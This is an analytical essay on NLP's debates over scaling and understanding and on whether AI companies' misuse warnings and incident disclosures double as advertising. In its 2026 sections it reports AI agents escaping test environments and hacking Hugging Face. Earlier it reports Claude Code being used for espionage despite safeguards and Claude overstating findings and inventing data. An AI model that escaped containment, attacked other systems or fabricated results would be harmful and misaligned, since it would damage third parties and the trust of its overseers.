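The same thing soon happened with a better model and a harder test. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, Samuel Bowman, a computational linguist at New York University, doubted that computers understood much of what they processed, so he and his collaborators built a benchmark called GLUE to measure that understanding. The magazine reports that the best systems at first scored no more than 69 out of 100 across GLUE's nine tasks, and that Google's BERT scored 80.5 six months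 later.

Researchers then studied how BERT had achieved its scores. When they removed the statistical quirks from the argument comprehension test on which it had done so well, its score fell to chance. Another group found that BERT relied heavily on shared words when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system that does this will accept that "the lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "the judge thanked the lawyer". On examples designed to defeat the shortcut, BERT did worse than chance. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* compared such results to the apparent arithmetic of Clever Hans, a horse that was reading people's body language.

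Finding flaws in new methods also became a respectable career. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers, who described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important paper, everyone applies the new method to every task they can find. When the easy gains run out, work on the method's flaws becomes prominent. Most interviewees gave low status to the rush to apply a new method, and one called the later work on its flaws "the more interesting research". Interviewees also complained that reviewers cared most about higher benchmark scores. So the habit of stressing failure developed alongside a race for high scores, which researchers could easily feel they were resisting.

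### Old ideas made bigger

The belief that more data and larger models bring better results is older than BERT. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) traces an earlier era of scale to translation systems from 2005, which counted short sequences of words in enormous collections of text. Translations improved steadily as the collections grew. The neural networks that came next improved little when made larger. Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, kept improving as they grew. BERT, a transformer, had 340 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and by early 2021 Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion.

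The computer scientist Rich Sutton gave the best-known statement of the belief in scaling in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that general methods that make use of computing power work best in the end, "and by a large margin". The lesson was bitter for linguists because it implied that their knowledge of language would not be needed.

Bowman came to believe in scaling while checking the scores that research teams submitted to his benchmark. He noticed that more and more of the good scores came from "old or simple ideas scaled up". He told Quanta Magazine (2025), which interviewed 19 NLP researchers about these years, that most people assumed transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. He began asking what would happen if the trend continued for a few more years, and concluded that the systems would become powerful and the stakes would rise.

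Many of his colleagues thought this was naive. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalls that when a Google researcher presented the transformer to a group of academics, their main conclusion was that "this is all just hacks". Another research team decided it was a passing fad. Models had repeatedly earned high scores that turned out to have embarrassing explanations, so a colleague who was impressed by a new one could seem to be repeating the journalists' mistake of 2018. Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show his group that GPT-3 was a party trick. He gave it logic questions he expected it to fail, tried again, and eventually had to admit that it was much more than that.

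GPT-3 also made belief in scaling look like salesmanship, because OpenAI sold access to it and did not publish its code. Bowman remembers that for a while researchers frowned on studies that were mainly about GPT-3. Some dismissed them as "API science", meaning research done on a product through the company's paid interface. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen called it "product testing for free". The industry researchers behind the early work on scaling had never been much involved in academic NLP, and academics saw them as outsiders. Scaling also seemed easy. One person interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said it is "super simple" once you have the chips. A minority, however, thought that large models were showing surprising new abilities and that critics underestimated the engineering.

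Most of these complaints were reasonable. A scientist should worry about results that nobody outside a company can reproduce. But secrecy, price and ease have no bearing on whether a model ten times larger will work better. If these recollections are accurate, researchers who distrusted OpenAI as a source of science tended to distrust the forecast too. The recollections may not be entirely accurate, since Quanta's interviewees spoke after ChatGPT had shown who was right about several of these things.

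### The octopus

The strongest argument against the hype came from linguistics. Emily Bender of the University of Washington was tired of people on Twitter telling her that language models really do understand language, so she and Alexander Koller of Saarland University tried to settle the matter with a peer-reviewed paper. The paper won an award at the field's main conference, but the dispute continued.

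Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language. They represent it as a set of pairs, each matching an expression with a communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses the expression to get across. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict text. Because its training data contains many expressions but no intents, they conclude that no amount of text will teach it meaning.

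Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which replies usually follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes how to build a coconut catapult, it can pass by replying "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to tell her. When Bender and Koller typed her plea for help into OpenAI's GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

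Bender and Koller's complaint about language was fair, and it holds however good the models later became. The paper that introduced BERT described training "a model that understands sentence relationships". They argued that if "understands" had its human sense, the claim went far beyond the evidence, and if it had a technical sense, the paper should have defined it. They also thought such wording fed hype in the press.

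Bender and Koller's argument about meaning has limits, some of which they set themselves. It does not cover models that also learn from pictures, or from examples that people have labelled. It also gives little guidance on what a text-only model will be able to do. Bender and Koller predicted that such a model would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, but they also suggested that if one learned to translate as well as systems trained on matched translations, accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding. Since the argument is compatible with that success, it cannot be used to rule out particular tasks.

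A program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it grasps meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, just as Russell's argument did not depend on the machine being conscious. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at Bender's university, wrote a paper-length reply, *To Dissect an Octopus*, and got her to correct a draft.

### Stochastic parrots

Timnit Gebru worked on AI ethics at Google, studying the harm AI was already doing. People around her kept saying that OpenAI's model was bigger and that Google had to build an even bigger one. She asked Bender whether anyone had written about the possible downsides of building bigger models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) grew out of that question.

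Much of the paper is about the resources used to train language models and the people harmed as a result. By one estimate, training a single BERT model took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. With some methods, a gain of a tenth of a point on a standard translation score cost $150,000 in computing. The people most exposed to climate change, such as those in the Maldives or Sudan, were unlikely to get a model in their own language. Internet text also over-represents young people, people in rich countries, and racist and misogynistic views. Bender and her colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could document properly.

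They had two further worries. The first was that language models could mislead people. A model, they wrote, stitches together sequences of words according to probability "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". People read intention into fluent text anyway, and extremists could use a model to fill their message boards with imaginary supporters. The second worry was that researchers were wasting effort. About a quarter of the papers they sampled from leading NLP conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and they doubted that beating one benchmark after another was bringing anyone closer to machines that understand language.

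Bender and colleagues accepted that transformers had kept benefiting from larger architectures and more data, and they expected the trend to continue for as long as performance rose. They questioned whether the gains justified the downsides, not whether scaling would keep working. Some of the harms they describe get worse as models improve, since convincing propaganda does more damage than gibberish. Their claim about capability was that no actual language understanding was taking place, which they based on Bender and Koller's argument and on tests designed to trick models from around BERT's time.

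Researchers nevertheless took the paper as a demand to choose sides. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India thought it raised issues the field should consider, but disliked seeing the whole community split into camps for and against it. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, remembers the question as "Are you pro- or anti-LLM?" (large language model). That left little room for people who were worried because they thought scaling would work.

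### Underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) named the opposite of hype "underclaiming", which he defined as making research claims that imply the best current systems are significantly less capable than they are. His examples came from published papers, some of them prominent.

The first was Jia and Liang's trick with the distracting sentence. Researchers went on citing it for years as a fact about neural networks in general. An award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen used it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems". But Jia and Liang had tested systems from before BERT. Bowman collected later results on the same material, given here as scores out of 100 for how closely a system's answers match the accepted ones:

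| System | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | Harder trick set | Easier trick set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the harder set, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points in 2017 to 31 in 2019. The weakness remained, since XLNet still lost 20 points when someone added a misleading sentence. But anyone who knew only the 2017 figure would have badly misjudged the state of things in 2019, and Bowman could find no results for newer models.

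Bowman's second example was the delay before anyone examined a model's weaknesses. He randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the published analysis was nearly three years. A later check on another conference found a gap of two years. Careful analysis takes time, and Bowman didn't blame researchers for that. But anyone surveying the literature ends up comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. DeBERTa was similar enough to BERT that researchers could have run most of the same analyses on it.

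Bowman also objected to how people cited Bender and Koller's paper. He thought its central claim was sound under some definitions of meaning, but others treated it as a finding about what models could do. One pair of researchers cited it as showing that meaning can't be learned from form alone, then proposed to address the problem with a new training technique that used only form.

Some test sets misled people in another way. Their makers ask people to write questions until a particular model gets one wrong, and keep only the questions it failed, so that model will score zero however capable it is. A careful human would also score zero on a set built against them in this way, which is possible because people disagree about the right answers. Bowman criticised "Stochastic Parrots" for citing results on similarly selected data as evidence that no understanding was taking place.

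Ten papers are a small sample, and Bowman chose many of the quotations himself. The papers show that respected researchers were understating what models could do, but not how often they did so.

He thought this was harmful even for people who cared only about present problems. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications, and a researcher who wants to stop it says that such models don't understand language. The company can see that the tool saves its staff a lot of work, so it stops listening, even when the researcher adds that the model discriminates against women, which may well be true. Bowman called this strategic underclaiming and thought it could easily backfire, especially because the people using a system are often not the people it hurts.

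Bowman worried that people don't prepare for something they think is impossible, and he warned against the complacency in Ng's line about overpopulation on Mars. He briefly introduced his NLP colleagues to the arguments for catastrophic risk, which they rarely discussed. None was conclusive, he said, but all had survived straightforward attempts to refute them. One foundation had already spent over $200 million on such risks, and the researchers working on them were turning to language models but had little contact with NLP researchers. Bowman argued that NLP needed to put more work into understanding and controlling its systems if the fears were justified. If they were mistaken, NLP researchers were well placed to explain why, which could save a lot of money and prevent bad regulation. Either task required an up-to-date understanding of what the systems could do.

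Bowman insisted that hype was real and harmful too, and he criticised a prominent 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human level. His argument could still easily sound like a defence of hype to a colleague worn out by press releases. He proposed a modest remedy, which was that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody had designed the test to trick it. He was at a university when he wrote the paper, and anyone can check his figures, although a suspicious reader can now find a motive in his later job at Anthropic, which sells language models.

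### What the field thought it believed

In May and June 2022, Bowman, Julian Michael and nine others ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, which asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 qualified by having written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. They made up about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that condition.

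The sample was skewed. Of the respondents, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. More respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter (37%) than through any other channel, and almost three-quarters worked in universities. The percentages below leave out those who answered that a question was badly posed or that they didn't know enough.

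| Statement | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The first row has the largest gap in the survey. Respondents thought nearly half their colleagues were convinced that scaling would be enough, but only about one in six were. Their estimates were much more accurate on whether models could understand language, a question people had argued about openly for years.

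The survey reached only one researcher in twenty, so the predictions could in principle have been right and the sample unrepresentative. But the researchers who didn't respond would have had to believe in scaling at nearly three times the rate of those who did.

The 17% figure understates how many respondents expected much from larger models, because the statement was extreme. It allowed for all the computing power and data that might exist this century, but it ruled out any new technique and required success on practically every important problem. A narrow majority, 57%, agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI, and 58% thought AGI should be an important concern for NLP researchers. Respondents had to decide for themselves what AGI meant. Many evidently thought both that scaling was producing progress and that the field was putting too much emphasis on it.

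Concern about the consequences also extended beyond enthusiasts. Some 73% of respondents agreed that automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" is a weak word, and a stupid system in charge of something important might cause such a catastrophe. Still, several respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than nuclear war. Twice as many people accepted the possibility of catastrophe as accepted the strong claim for scaling, so most of the first group cannot have been repeating the scaling companies' sales pitch.

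The survey results suggest how sceptics of scaling could have come to feel outnumbered, although Michael and colleagues did not ask about this. Most respondents followed research discussions on Twitter, where a new record from a large laboratory got a great deal of attention. They expected industry to produce the most cited papers of the next decade, and 74% thought private firms had too much influence. Those who thought so were also more likely to object to the focus on scale. A linguist who saw attention, money and citations go to work on scaling could reasonably assume that most of her colleagues believed in it. She would then see another paper about a model's failures as a small act of resistance, even though most of its reviewers probably agreed with her.

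Few researchers in the field believed in scaling, but the field thought that half did. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, came across the survey at his first big conference. He remembers a linguistic side, a side somewhere in the middle, and "a completely crazy side" that thought scaling would lead to general intelligence. He dismissed that last group. OpenAI released ChatGPT about five months after the survey closed.

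## Withheld models and published incidents read as advertising

A company that withholds a model because criminals might misuse it also tells customers and investors that the model is good at something. The evidence that it could be misused is also evidence of its ability. A program that writes convincing fake news, for example, can probably write convincing advertisements. Outsiders usually need the model or the traces an attack left behind to judge the danger for themselves, and a cautious company has reasons not to share either.

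A company's warning about its model is weak evidence of danger if it brings free publicity and requires no sacrifice, because a company with a harmless model might issue it too. The evidence is stronger when the company gives up sales or admits a mistake, and stronger still when someone with no stake checks the claim.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, the model could often continue it coherently for a page or more. OpenAI also reported that only about half the samples were reasonable, even on topics common in the training text, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

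OpenAI said it would not release the trained GPT-2 model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse and send spam. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment. It was not sure the decision was right, and it knew other researchers could reproduce the work. It wanted to give the field time to discuss what to publish, as biologists and security researchers already did. The post promised to return to the subject in six months and ended with a note that OpenAI was hiring.

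OpenAI had emailed selected journalists on condition that they publish nothing until an agreed time, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, so the stories all appeared together. The Guardian's headline was "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse". Wired called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". OpenAI later said it had meant only that it wasn't completely sure the model was safe, not that it knew it to be dangerous, and that its worry was about text generators in general. The Next Web blamed the email for mixing news about one system with a discussion of how to release such systems.

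Researchers were annoyed that journalists had seen the model before they had. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, wrote that no researcher he knew of had seen the large version and that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment. The EFF said nobody could tell how advanced or frightening the model was without access to it.

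EFF also objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means telling a software maker about a flaw privately, then publishing it once the maker has had time to fix it. But the public's readiness to believe fake news wasn't a flaw that anyone could fix with an update, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model. EFF thought secrecy would slow down only the people trying to understand the risk, while powerful institutions reproduced the model anyway.

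Others thought OpenAI wanted attention. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused it of using the danger as clickbait. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

Zachary Lipton, another machine-learning researcher, wrote in a blog post that Zeus News carries that both sides might be partly right. He found it plausible that the fake articles had worried OpenAI's staff. He had considered such text a risk to society since 2015, when he trained networks to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he also thought OpenAI had a habit of publicising immature work and playing up its safety implications. He was most puzzled that GPT-2 was good, ordinary research, which any of dozens of laboratories might have produced a month or two later. If so, withholding it achieved nothing. When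 a reader pointed out that OpenAI had admitted this and only hoped to buy time, Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

Another of Lipton's readers, who had published on machine learning decades earlier, said he hadn't known that programs could now write such coherent passages. Specialists found the advance routine because they had watched each step. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought, but she also said that comparing an earlier chatbot to GPT-2 was like comparing "a dripping faucet to Niagara Falls".

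Not all the criticism was about publicity. The Gradient ran an essay asking OpenAI to open source the model. It also ran *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

### What OpenAI found in nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a 124-million-parameter version in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside partners under legal agreements. Students also reproduced GPT-2 independently. One, at the Technical University of Munich, decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

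In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that OpenAI staff had monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. The staff found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and those people seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If they were right, coverage of the warning had given some people the idea of misusing GPT-2, though apparently not the ability to do so.

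The outside partners' results were mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and two other ideologies. In a Cornell survey of how credible people found GPT-2's writing, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but cautions that OpenAI could not know about every threat, such as government hackers, who would not discuss their plans on a public forum.

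This record doesn't show that the original fear was groundless. OpenAI withheld the strongest version for most of those nine months, so the small amount of misuse could mean either that the model was harmless or that the delay worked. But Lipton's point about other laboratories held up, since students had reproduced the model. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable.

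The claim that the whole exercise was a stunt is harder to believe, because OpenAI kept to its timetable and published findings that made its warning look overdone. The teams behind Grover and CTRL, two other text generators, also took precautions or studied the risks before or during release. But OpenAI was then a non-profit without a product to sell, so withholding GPT-2 cost it no revenue. The Next Web doubted that many people would read the sober follow-up articles as eagerly as the headlines.

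### The espionage report

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two signatories of the GPT-2 announcement, later helped to found Anthropic, which faced much the same accusation in November 2025 over a report on its own product. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) described a group that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to spy on other organisations. The group had targeted about 30, including technology companies, banks and government bodies, and Claude had done 80–90% of the work (SecureWorld, 2025). Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

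Security researchers quickly expressed doubts. Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont complained more specifically that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that attackers leave behind. Security teams use these traces to look for the same intruders in their own systems, and publishing them would have given outsiders something to check.

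Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He was generalising from his own frustrating experience with such tools, which is reasonable evidence about ordinary use but weaker evidence about what a determined group with time could do. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* found as much scepticism as alarm, and much of the doubt was about how independently Claude had worked.

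The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He worked for Meta, which gave away its own models, so he too had an interest in the matter.

The report was an odd advertisement, because Anthropic had to admit that spies had used its product despite its safeguards, which is embarrassing for a company that sells itself on safety. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made data up. Creative Collaboration's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article, includes that passage. Still, the figure that made the headlines, that AI did 80–90% of the work, was the one outsiders could least check. It depends on how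 the tasks are divided and counted, and the 10–20% that people did may have included the most important decisions.

Later events made the general claim easier to believe. In June 2026 intelligence agencies warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In September Anthropic published another misuse report, which an outside catalogue of cyber threats indexes under 37 numbered groups. But that report comes from the same company, and AI's abilities in 2026 don't confirm a percentage from 2025.

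### The restricted releases of 2026

By 2026 both companies had large businesses, so withholding a model meant giving up sales. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview without making it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company showed at launch that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Someone without access could read this as a reason for caution or as a description of a very desirable product.

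In July, however, Anthropic gave outsiders a way to check some of what Mythos Preview had produced, though the model itself remained unreleased. The company's researchers had used it to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK result was extremely easy to verify, because Anthropic could send people the code and let them test it against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to check. A machine-checkable proof helps in such cases, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

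OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, as Lawfare recounted in October 2026. A company can't easily invent a government request as publicity, though it might welcome the attention.

OpenAI's next restriction came when money was a more obvious consideration. On 1 September it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release Astra broadly soon, but at first only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) discussed this alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Both companies had to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were acceptably safe. A "critical" rating could worry a regulator and impress an investor, whatever OpenAI's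 reasons for giving it. Trusted testers can check such a rating better than journalists could have in 2019, although OpenAI chooses the testers.

### Agents that hacked other systems

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted that December. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI said in a report on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

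Incidents like this are difficult to explain as advertising. Hugging Face was a separate company with its own records, so it could have contradicted a false account. OpenAI also admitted that it had failed to control its models and had been slow to respond, an admission that invites lawsuits and regulation. A company that only wanted to show off its models' hacking skills had safer ways to do so, although the incident did show that the models were capable, and a determined reader could still see some marketing in it.

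Critics had more to question the next day, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. The signatories, some of whom sold AI for cyber defence, also pointed out that such AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Doubts about their motives matter much more for the letter than for the breach, because the letter was a forecast and the breach had already happened.

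### The cryptography statement

In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption that protects the internet. Employees of the AI companies had been posting vague hints, which The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* likens to the clues in a "Knives Out" film. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic published a paper about post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It described a theoretical weakness in two of the new algorithms, but only a quantum computer far beyond any that exists could exploit it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep switching to the new methods as planned, according to Woollacott's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026).

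Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic's AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn't break anything*, accused Anthropic of warning the world about a bomb and then saying there was no bomb. Walsh, who works in cybersecurity, complained that people in his field had wasted a week answering questions about rumours while investors gained from the excitement. He was right that Anthropic's paper did not threaten any encryption in use, as the company had said. He admitted that he couldn't assess advanced cryptography but thought such scare campaigns were "easy to spot".

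He had assumed there was nothing beyond the paper. The next day, 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of other discoveries, which affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects these reactions.

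On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's paper. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness and said most people need not worry about their bank accounts.

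Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the US government promptly and that the announcement of 2 December referred to these findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

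Whitehouse's confirmation makes it very hard to argue that the companies invented the finding. The NCSC has no shares to sell, and he spoke before the joint statement came out. But the agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and he did not explain how anyone had checked it, so his confirmation may not be fully independent of the NSA's. He also left it to the NSA to say who had made the discovery. This matters because the finding would advertise AI only if the AI had done the hard part. ABC News' headline, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), credits the models, but the companies wrote that researchers had found the weaknesses while testing models. No public evidence shows how much of the work was done by the models and how much by the researchers.

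The public also doesn't know how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that neither the companies nor the US government had said whether the findings break any algorithm or merely weaken the assumptions behind it. He calls the disclosure "messy and confusing" and says it left room for increasingly dire speculation. The employees who had posted hints are partly to blame for that.

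The secrecy is much easier to defend than it was with GPT-2. In 2019, EFF objected that OpenAI had nobody to tell and no fix to wait for. In 2026, the companies could tell the government, and organisations could protect themselves by switching to existing standards. Publishing the methods before those organisations had switched would have helped attackers. The companies have not said when they will publish, so for now cryptographers have to trust the agencies.

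| Case | What the company claimed | What outsiders could check | What later emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | People might use a fluent text generator for fake news, impersonation and spam | A small version and a technical paper; researchers could not use the full model at first | Students reproduced it; OpenAI found talk of misuse but no strong evidence of it, and released the full model in November |
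| Espionage report, November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored spies had Claude do 80–90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations | Little, since Anthropic published no indicators of compromise | Intelligence agencies gave similar warnings in 2026, but these do not confirm the percentage |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own | The HAWK result, which Green considered extremely easy to verify | The model also helped researchers find new weaknesses in cryptography |
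| GPT-5.6 and Astra, 2026 | Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability | Trusted testers could try Astra's strongest abilities | Lawfare reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | OpenAI's models had hacked another company inadvertently | Hugging Face could compare OpenAI's account with its own records | OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner |
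| Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | Researchers testing unreleased models had found flaws in cryptography now in use | Governments received details; the public received none | The NCSC called the discovery new and valid; its severity and the AI's share of the work remain unknown |

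## The charge that extinction warnings serve the companies

A warning that AI might kill everyone is harder to check than a warning that a model is good at hacking, because outsiders can ask to see the flaws the model found but can't inspect an extinction in advance. People therefore tend to judge the extinction warning by who is giving it, and since 2023 that has often been someone who runs or works for an AI company. Many critics have concluded that the warnings serve those companies. Some say the warnings advertise the companies' products, and others say they invite rules that will keep competitors out.

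### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 Medium essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a phrase the British socialist writer Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel's main targets were academics, journalists and film-makers. A company might boast, for instance, that its targeted advertisements can control what people do, and a critic might write a book about this frightening power without checking whether the advertisements work. The book would give the critic an important subject and the company what looks like independent confirmation. Vinsel's examples included Shoshana Zuboff's work on "surveillance capitalism" and the documentary *The Social Dilemma*.

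This is criti-hype only if the company's boast is inflated. If the advertisements really did control people, the book would be a public service.

Journalists soon applied the idea of criti-hype to AI. Vice used it for fears about AGI in a podcast episode, *cyber big tech wants you to think ai will kill us all*, and admitted that its own technology desk was often fond of that sort of doom. By 2026 the meaning had shifted. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) describes criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Vinsel had described outsiders who believed an industry's boasts, whereas Jones describes an industry that criticises itself on purpose. This changes a charge of gullibility into something close to a charge of deceit, which needs evidence about what the speakers want as well as about what the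 technology can do.

Vinsel's original sense still applies to people hostile to the industry. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that people who protest against "AI" as if it were a single agent end up reinforcing corporate hype and power.

Green (2026) argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype is a problem because it helps the industry gather power and resources, not because it misdescribes AI. He wants opponents to undermine the legitimacy of the people who spread it. On this view, an accurate warning could do as much harm as a false one. The position is consistent, but if "hype" means speech that helps the industry, a warning can be both hype and true, and most people who hear it called hype will assume it is false.

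### Warnings as advertising

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, makes the advertising charge in a form that is hard to refute. He argues that AI companies spend so much that they can recoup the money only if people and businesses use AI in nearly everything they do. Investors therefore need to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and few things suggest power as strongly as the ability to end the human race. He jokes that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely "handle some work emails".

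Serazio's argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replied that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it.

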